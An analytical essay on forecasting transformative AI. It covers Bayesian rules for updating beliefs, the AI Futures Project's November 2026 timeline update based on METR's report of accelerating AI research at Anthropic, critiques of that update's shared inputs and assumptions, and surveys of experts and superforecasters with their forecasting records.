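Suppose someone's probability of transformative AI by the end of 2030 goes from 50% to 20%, back to 50%, down to 20% and back to 50%. Each change is 0.3, which is 0.09 when squared, so the total movement is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, compared with an expected 0.25 at most. They are also exactly as uncertain as when they started.

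This is suspicious but doesn't prove that the person was irrational, because 0.25 is only an average and a run of conflicting evidence can push anyone above it. Augenblick and Rabin show that movement from a 50% start exceeds 5 at most 5% of the time, and their numerical work suggests that the true 5% cutoff is nearer 1.31. The 1/*k* bound is stricter for this particular pattern. The chance of ever falling from 50% to 20% is at most 62.5%, and the chance of then returning to 50% is at most 40%, so the chance of making the round trip twice is at most about 6%. But that calculation tests a pattern chosen after the fact, and many others would have looked just as erratic.

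Small changes use up very little of the expected movement. A person starting at 50% could make 2,500 changes of one percentage point before their movement reached 0.25, but only 25 changes of ten points. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that changes of 1% in most weeks can be perfectly rational, though it advises against making them on purpose. It also notes that people often revise in larger jumps, partly because they only occasionally work out a new number and partly because they leave emotional ups and downs out of the figures they report.

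Real forecasters change their forecasts too much on average. Augenblick and Rabin examined 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. Each person's tendency to do this was fairly stable. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. These people were forecasting events that would soon be settled, so they had more chance to learn from feedback than anyone forecasting transformative AI.

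### Testing sceptics and forecasters

The averaging rule is most useful against sceptics who make their belief depend on a future event. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who gives doom less than a 1 in 1,000 chance until the argument passes academic review. If there is a 10% chance that a leading journal will publish it, and publication would raise the sceptic's estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above 1 in 1,000. A sceptic who says "I'll believe it when AI makes a major scientific discovery" should likewise say how likely that discovery is and how much it would change their estimate.

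The movement test can't show that a sceptic who never changes their forecast is too stubborn. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person can be highly likely to change their forecast very little on a single question, as when the probability of an event rises slightly each day that nothing goes wrong. To show stubbornness, a critic needs the sceptic's record on many questions.

Forecasters who revise often are also hard to test for overreaction, because they usually publish dates rather than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be rational unless the observer also knows how spread out the forecaster's probabilities were. If the spread is known, the expected sum of squared changes in the average date equals the variance of the original distribution, which is 64 for a standard deviation of eight years. Moving the date three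 years later and then three years earlier contributes only 18, so revisions in both directions, like the AI Futures Project's, need not show overreaction. A fairer test would track the probability that forecasters give to one fixed claim, such as TED-AI by the end of 2030.

Believers sometimes point out that everyone else keeps moving towards their position. Lewis shows that this is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and an overconfident forecaster gives each 99%. The crowd will probably move towards the forecaster on about nine of them. The forecaster looks far-sighted but still scores worse overall, like the person who gave each of ten claims a 1% chance when one came true.

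Some believers also break the averaging rule outright. Carlsmith recalls someone worried about AI saying in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. If fast progress is evidence for an early date, slow progress must be evidence against it, though not necessarily equally strong evidence.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. This is a reason to expect errors on both sides. A forecaster who follows every product launch sees a lot of weak evidence and may overreact to it, while a sceptic who looks at the subject every few years is more likely to face a large change all at once and respond too little.

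### Is the later self more reliable?

These tests assume that a person's later beliefs will be reasonable. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses cases in which deferring to them would be foolish. For example, someone about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly should not be 99% sure of it now. Briggs concludes that the rule of deferring to your later beliefs strictly applies only to people who are certain they will respond properly to true evidence. Those who are nearly certain should come close to following it.

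Carlsmith mentions people with a phobia of flying, who shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash today just because they will be terrified on the plane. Fear could distort later beliefs about AI in the same way, so the 25% in the timelines example counts only as far as the milestone would justify it. If the person thinks the milestone would justify 15% and panic would add the rest, the lowest consistent estimate today drops from 12.5% to 7.5%, which is still above the 5% they started with.

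Carlsmith calls this a matter of judgement and usually trusts his later self, who will have seen more. He adds that the same trust should apply if he meets very advanced AI and feels calm. Writing down in advance how far a given milestone should move the estimate makes it harder to dismiss every future alarm as panic while accepting every reassurance.

A more serious worry is that people can be argued out of sound defences. Carlsmith concedes that those who urge others to ignore their gut are sometimes trying to get past such defences, knowingly or not, and he asks readers to be especially wary when he questions theirs. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* recommends estimating how convincing you would expect a one-sided case to look, and changing your mind only if the actual case is better or worse than that. It also points out that people can have good reasons they can't put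 into words. A reader who can't immediately answer an argument for rapid change doesn't have to accept it.

The averaging rule allows this caution. Someone who stays at 5% and expects no likely event to move them far is being consistent, although they may still be wrong. But the rule can do harm if people use it to defend an old number. Someone who once said 0.1% and now finds 10% reasonable may cling to 0.1% because, under the rule, such a large change should have been very unlikely. Carlsmith advises admitting that the first number was a mistake, as he did with his 5%.

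### The cost of feeling it

Making a belief vivid can be harmful even when the belief is reasonable. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student reports becoming depressed, losing motivation, putting off exams and thinking less clearly after coming to feel beliefs about AI that had previously been only intellectual. Their judgements about AI safety improved somewhat, but not enough to be worth it.

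This is one person's experience, and the student gives several reasons why others might fare better. The student had a history of obsessive rumination, was facing other difficulties at the time, and had also begun to feel the certainty of their own death. They had always been good at acting on beliefs they did not feel, so they had little to gain from feeling them. But one commenter knew of other people whose mental health had suffered after they took in pessimistic beliefs about AI.

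Carlsmith replied that how to handle such feelings in practice is a separate question from how much they count as evidence. The averaging rule concerns only the second question. A person can discover that their estimate should have been 13.5% rather than 5%, and change their plans, without trying to imagine a world in which the forecast came true.

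## How do you test a reasoned forecast that most people reject?

Readers can test a forecast piece by piece if the forecasters publish its parts. The AI Futures Project published the parts of its forecast on 10 November 2026, when it moved the forecast sharply earlier. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected rapid change soonest, gave only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues, who wrote the update, all expected it in 2027. They had several reasons, but a report by the evaluator METR influenced them most.

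### From test scores to a date

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

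METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer. A pace of 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The answer varies widely within METR's range of uncertainty.

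| Pace compared with the old rate | AI speed-up if AI causes 80% of the acceleration | AI speed-up if AI causes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

The group then used six methods to get from the speed-up to a date.

| Method | What it uses | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
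| Labour speed-up | Staff's own reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per index point | The growing effect of each further point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in which AI improves AI | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

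"Research taste" is skill at choosing which experiments to run. For the filtered model, the group kept only the runs of its existing simulation of AI progress in which AI was speeding progress up 1.7-fold in November 2026. The date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because runs that pass both tests show slower growth than those that pass only the first.

These results underlie the group's forecast of SAR in 2027 and its 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

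### What the model had predicted

Explaining a result is easier than predicting it, so the group's earlier forecast matters. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, its model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. If METR's figures are right, the model's forecast was poor.

The low probability is also a reason to doubt the figures. At odds of 4 to 96, it takes evidence with a likelihood ratio above 24 to make such a speed-up more likely than not. METR's estimate is probably weaker evidence than that, since METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were only 1.3. Someone who fully trusted the August model should therefore have concluded that the true speed-up was probably smaller than 1.7.

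Lifland and colleagues instead trusted the measurement over the model. That is reasonable, but it counts against the filtered model, which keeps the same structure and assumptions about its settings. The filtered model's early date comes from a small, unusual set of runs. In the typical run of that set, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Yet METR reported that AI could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Both could be true, because a system with good taste may lack other skills, but researchers at Anthropic could check whether AI has that taste.

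The group's earlier revisions suggest where the model went wrong. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model published with *AI 2027*. A significant reason was that the group had come to expect smaller speed-ups from AI before coding was fully automated. The METR report casts doubt on that lower expectation.

In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He revised it partly because measurements showed faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, and he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also made a judgement that an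 Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one year, rather than three, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) left the dates almost unchanged and felt "somewhat more confident" in them. This was in August, less than three months before the surprise. They had added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It subtracts one from the speed-up, because a speed-up of one means no help. It then estimates how fast the result doubles and extends the trend until AI can work without the programmers.

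A well-calibrated forecaster will see a 4% event about once in 25 tries, so one miss doesn't prove that the group was overconfident. Others had made similar forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. But six weeks before the METR report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with one of its models. Mowshowitz thinks people who were shocked in November had ignored what the companies had already told them.

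### Six methods and one company

Five of the six methods put SAR in 2027 and the sixth puts it in 2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share inputs. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and both depend on METR's estimate of the recent pace. One version of the index-point method depends on the accuracy of the staff reports used in the labour method. The automation method uses Anthropic's own figures. If something about Anthropic's data is misleading, most of the dates will be wrong together.

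A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* equally accurate estimates have errors that correlate at *r*, their average is as good as that of

**n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

independent estimates. Six estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 1.7. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but it is clearly well above zero.

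Davidson's toy model adds less than the table suggests. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep improving itself through better software, without faster growth in computing power. Many sceptics reject that assumption, so the model's prediction should not move them. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the evidence on that assumption "could still go either way" and feels less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

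Outside analysts can repeat a calculation without adding new evidence. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation figures and found that AI might do nearly all the company's research by the end of 2027. Todd noted that this agreed with other methods. But because he extended the same graph as Lifland and colleagues, his result confirms only that they extended it sensibly.

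Data from other companies would be a better check, and the available data suggest slower acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that when METR included models from all developers, the pace was 1.4 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration too, its speed-up would be about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range and hardly surprising. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

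### Which link carries the conclusion?

A reader can find the links that matter most by weakening each one and seeing how the dates change. The straight-line method needs the faster pace of progress to last, whether or not AI caused it. If Anthropic got a temporary boost, perhaps from a single large purchase of computers for experiments, SAR would come later than this method predicts. The 80% figure matters more for what happens next, because progress can speed itself up only if AI is doing the work.

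Outsiders can barely check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who accepts the figure is therefore trusting METR's judgement, which is easier to trust because METR took no payment from Anthropic and openly criticised the redactions.

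The forecast for TED-AI also assumes a step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues that the report has no bearing on this step. METR studied how AI research speeds up, so its report gives no evidence for or against the view that progress in law or biology must wait for data from those fields.

Suppose SAR has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027. TED-AI must also be better than people at AI research, so its chance of arriving before 2028 is 70% multiplied by the chance that its other required abilities follow before the year ends. That second chance has to be 50% for the result to be 35%, and 93% for it to be 65%. A reader who accepts the 70% but puts the second chance at 20% gets 14%.

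Mowshowitz expects the second step to be quick because a company could use SAR to build better AI, but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are wrong to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear answers would hold AI back, but hasn't studied the question enough to take a firm position. The METR data can't settle the question, so the TED-AI forecast deserves more doubt than the SAR forecast.

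### What else could explain faster progress?

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably contributed in late 2025, but the details are redacted. Tadepalli points to one factor METR did not rule out, the computing power researchers use for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more computers to test their ideas on, so Anthropic's experimental computing has very likely grown faster than before.

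In a model by Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, doubling experimental computing relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. Tadepalli expects the extra computing to matter roughly as much as AI's help to researchers. If two equal factors made progress 1.9 times as fast, each would multiply it by about 1.38. Doubling experimental computing contributes less than that, which leaves a factor of about 1.53 for AI and everything else. The objection therefore lowers AI's share of the speedup, but on these numbers AI could still account for the larger part.

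The cause of AI progress matters for the forecast even if the pace is the same. Anthropic can copy a better AI researcher cheaply, but it has to buy more chips and find electricity for them. Progress that depends on ever more computing power for experiments would therefore be harder to sustain than progress that comes from better AI researchers.

In the feedback loop, better AI does more research work, which increases total research effort, which in turn produces better AI. Davidson, who wrote a few days before Tadepalli's reply, argues that anyone who doubts that AI now does much more of the work must explain the faster progress in some other way. Perhaps each unit of effort now produces more progress than expected, but that would also strengthen the loop. Davidson allows an exception if hiring or experimental computing grew much faster, and Tadepalli's explanation depends on that exception.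 Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing how fast its experimental computing has grown.

Davidson also thinks the data are evidence against the extreme view that extra research work barely helps unless computing power grows faster. The data aren't a test of the more moderate view that computing power will eventually limit progress to several times today's pace. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

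Tadepalli argues that if help from internal AI systems determined which company progressed fastest, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Instead, its new Gemini models caught up on public benchmarks. This counts against a runaway lead for any one company, though Tadepalli concedes that the gap between the companies' unreleased models may be larger. Gemini's catching up is also weak evidence about the industry as a whole, since AI could be speeding up all three companies.

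### Turning disbelief into a testable claim

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra explains that progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

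Better algorithms in turn require both research work and experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of the work:

**required speed-up of researchers = (speed-up of algorithms)²**

Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 for the researchers. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the researchers' figure might need to be around 10 today. Cotra notes that this fits the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported informally. But the requirement depends heavily on the split between work and experiments, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

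A tenfold speed-up is hard to picture. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That would achieve more than giving each researcher nine assistants, because ten people working side by side get in each other's way and repeat each other's work.

This difference is behind Tadepalli's estimate that a sevenfold speed-up would make frontier models worth more to Anthropic than 98% of its researchers. The figures fit a rule under which making everyone *s* times faster is worth as much as having *s*² times as many people. A sevenfold speed-up is then worth as much as 49 times the staff, so a company that kept the AI and lost 48 of every 49 researchers (about 98%) would do as well as the full staff would without it.

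| Speed-up of each researcher | Share of researchers a company would give up to keep its AI |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 7 | 98% |
| 12 | 99.3% |

At first, 98% may seem absurd in the same way as the original forecast, but the disbelief now concerns something people can investigate. Researchers at Anthropic know what their colleagues contribute and what the models do badly, and they get feedback on both every week. This question therefore meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition far better than the question of whether AI will transform the world.

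The survey of OpenAI's staff, which asked a similar question, suggested a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. In the model Tadepalli uses, that would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Doubling the computing used for experiments as well would bring the pace to roughly 1.4 times, which matches METR's figure for all developers but is well below the 1.9 for Anthropic. Tadepalli expects AI's true effect to be a little larger than the survey implies.

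People may also exaggerate when they report a speed-up. Tadepalli wrote a review of the METR report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a working week without AI. That is a fivefold gain, but Tadepalli does not get anything like it on other work. The wording of the question could matter too, because someone willing to report being "12 times" as productive might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

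An experiment avoids both problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same job, speeding up a program that trains an AI model. It randomly assigned each person Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

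This is more than the 1.3 from OpenAI's survey, though the two compare different models. Even if it held for all research work, Opus 4.6 would already have to make people 3.9 times as fast as they are without AI for the total gain to be sevenfold. That isn't impossible, and Anthropic's staff use stronger internal models. But the task had a clear score, which suits AI, and a researcher's job also includes deciding what to work on. The experiment is some evidence for a large speed-up, but it doesn't show a sevenfold one.

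METR could repeat the experiment with people who have no AI and with tasks that lack a clear score. A result near seven would answer much of Tadepalli's objection, and a result near 1.5 would mean something else was driving Anthropic's progress.

### Doubting the model itself

A reader may find no particular mistake and still suspect that the calculation as a whole is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg give a formula for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the event,

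**P(X) = P(A) × P(X given A) + P(not A) × P(X given not A)**

Suppose the argument gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. A reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the argument is sound, and would otherwise give TED-AI a 5% chance. The result is

**0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%**

Most of the 23% comes from the case where the argument is sound. Lowering the reader's alternative estimate from 5% to 1% reduces the answer only to about 21%, while lowering trust in the argument from 40% to 10% reduces it to 9.5%. To stay at 1%, someone would have to think the argument has at most a 2% chance of being sound, even if TED-AI would be impossible otherwise. Few people who call the forecast fantastical have examined it closely enough to be that sure.

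The AI researcher Ege Erdil reached a similar figure without this formula. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce, before 2029, AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Their deadline is a year later, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Both thought their disagreement was fairly small and that the world needed a plan in either case.

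The formula can also discount a forecast twice for the same doubt. Lifland and colleagues call their final probabilities "all-things-considered" forecasts, so they have already allowed for some errors in their models. A reader who lowers their 35–65% further should have a reason to think they allowed for too little error, such as the surprise in November or the shared inputs.

Sceptics also have to apply the formula to their own arguments. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that gives TED-AI a 0.1% chance of arriving before 2028. If the sceptic is 80% confident in the argument and would otherwise estimate 10%, the overall estimate is about 2.1%, more than twenty times what the argument alone gives. Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, admits that none of their reasons is conclusive.

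### A story is not a median forecast

People trust or distrust the November update partly because of the group's story *AI 2027*, which is easy to read as a prediction. But a story becomes less probable with each added detail. If it contains ten developments, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A story can therefore follow the most likely development at every point and still be unlikely to come true.

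A forecast of when a single event will happen can have a median, but a story about companies, governments and several generations of AI can't, because events can run ahead of it in one respect and behind it in another. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts progress on the story's measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. Quoting only one of these results could make the story look either prophetic or foolish.

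A single event with a deadline makes a fairer test. Suppose one forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and another gives it 5%. If it arrives by then, the first forecaster gave that outcome ten times the probability the second did. If it doesn't, the second gave that outcome only 1.9 times the probability the first did (95% against 50%). The absence of TED-AI by the end of 2027 would therefore be moderate evidence against the first forecast, but not a refutation.

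### When a good argument should not persuade

The arguments people encounter are rarely a random sample. If 20 groups study AI progress and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly finding a dramatic acceleration, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and people will share that group's report. METR's study is less open to this objection than most, because the team chose Anthropic before seeing the data. Selection can still affect how people react to it. Tadepalli calls the way people changed their forecasts afterwards "suspiciously asymmetric". You can check your own reaction by asking how far a finding of 1.2 would have moved your forecast in the other direction.

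In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander gives a more general reason for caution. He read books of alternative ancient history whose arguments seemed obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed just as right, and the replies to the rebuttals convinced him again. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in that field. If a false argument would persuade you as easily as a true one, being persuaded has a likelihood ratio of one and gives you no reason to change your opinion.

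Many readers are in that position with the November update. They can't judge whether a simulation of AI research has the right structure, and a skilled author could make either answer sound convincing. They can reasonably decline to change their minds based on the argument alone, even if they can't find a mistake in it.

Alexander restricts this policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he did not apply it to AI, since he later helped write *AI 2027*. A person who never acts on an argument will miss the true ones too, and will have to wait for everyone else to change their minds first.

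Checking parts of the update doesn't require that much expertise. A reader can see that the model gave the November result less than a 4% chance, that most of the methods use one company's data, and that the METR report doesn't address the step from SAR to TED-AI. They can also follow Tadepalli's 98% without knowing how to train a model. On the rest, a reader who can't judge the arguments has to rely on people who can, and in late 2026 those people disagreed by decades.

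## How much should the opinion of experts and forecasters count?

Before relying on other people's judgement, we need to know what they expect and how well they have predicted AI so far. The fullest record of current opinion is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying in the summer of 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

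### What the majority expects

Of the 277 experts on the LEAP panel who answered *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were at policy think tanks. The same questions went to about 1,000 members of the public and to 58 superforecasters, who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert dated AGI to 2050 and the median superforecaster to 2047. Both dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. The institute's two later waves, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, give no new date, so the latest consensus figure predates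 the events of autumn 2026, including the AI Futures Project's November update.

In the spring wave, panellists also rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Levels 9 and 10 together make a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, which is roughly what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI. Superforecasters put that chance at about 32%. A few very high answers can pull up an average, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that informed people regard rapid change as a fantasy.

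Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has asked people who publish at the main AI conferences and journals about a higher threshold: unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the surveys. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the first two dates below, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the third.

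| Survey | Respondents | Even odds by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

Over seven years, the researchers' expected wait shrank by 21 years. By contrast, I. J. Good's expected wait grew during the 1960s, which is the usual sign of a forecast that is too early.

### How wording changes the answer

The 2047 date depends heavily on the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for even odds was 2116. The two dates ought to be close, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps people who picture a whole job remember parts of it that they would never list as tasks. Changing the wording moved the date by 69 years, much more than the 14 years the task forecast had moved since 2016.

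An earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger effect. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", with examples of rare events such as lightning strikes for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Very few people already have a number in mind for such questions, so they base their answer on cues in the question.

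The institute also had to correct its account of a LEAP question. It had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

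Two panellists could both answer 23% and mean different things. One is sure that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case that 23% of the panel will call rapid, and so sees almost no chance that most of the panel will. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everybody will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

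Critics also objected that even the slowest scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert a day. Someone who expected less had no option to choose, although an author of the report replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale. The AGI question from spring 2026 avoids the main problem because it asks directly for the probability of a majority vote. Its date could still be later than the system's arrival if panellists take years to agree on whether it is AGI.

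### What forecasters missed

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what happened in AI.

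| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI progressed faster than both groups expected, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four questions were independent, the experts would have given the combined results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But one mistake about how fast language models improve would distort all four answers, so the fair ratio is probably closer to that for a single question, which is between 2 and 4, and this is only modest evidence in favour of the experts on AI.

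Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also thought machines would be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, sixty times the true figure. Readers therefore can't correct these groups' forecasts by assuming they always underestimate change.

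Forecasts about research mathematics were less accurate. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is a Millennium Prize problem. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, puts the effort at up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing.

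A median of 2054 leaves some chance of an early solution, about 4% in the first 21 months if the chance is the same every year. In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 60% by 2040, though their question also counted problems that AI substantially helped to solve. They disagreed widely about 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter gave at least 81% and another quarter at most 30%. Todd, who had argued publicly that AGI might well arrive by 2030, gave only 7% by the end of 2027.

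People closer to the work made better predictions, at least once they had seen some of it. In May 2026 an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old problem about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the proof to one of the leading journals without hesitation. This mathematician expected that progress would not level off soon, and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked. The Navier–Stokes solution came four months later. A mathematician who has judged hundreds of proofs meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition about how good a proof is, though not necessarily about how fast AI will improve.

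### Scoring everyone at once

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen within six months happened in six to eighteen months.

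| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

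Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts because events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate is somewhat lower. Revenue, however, grew faster than the story predicted.

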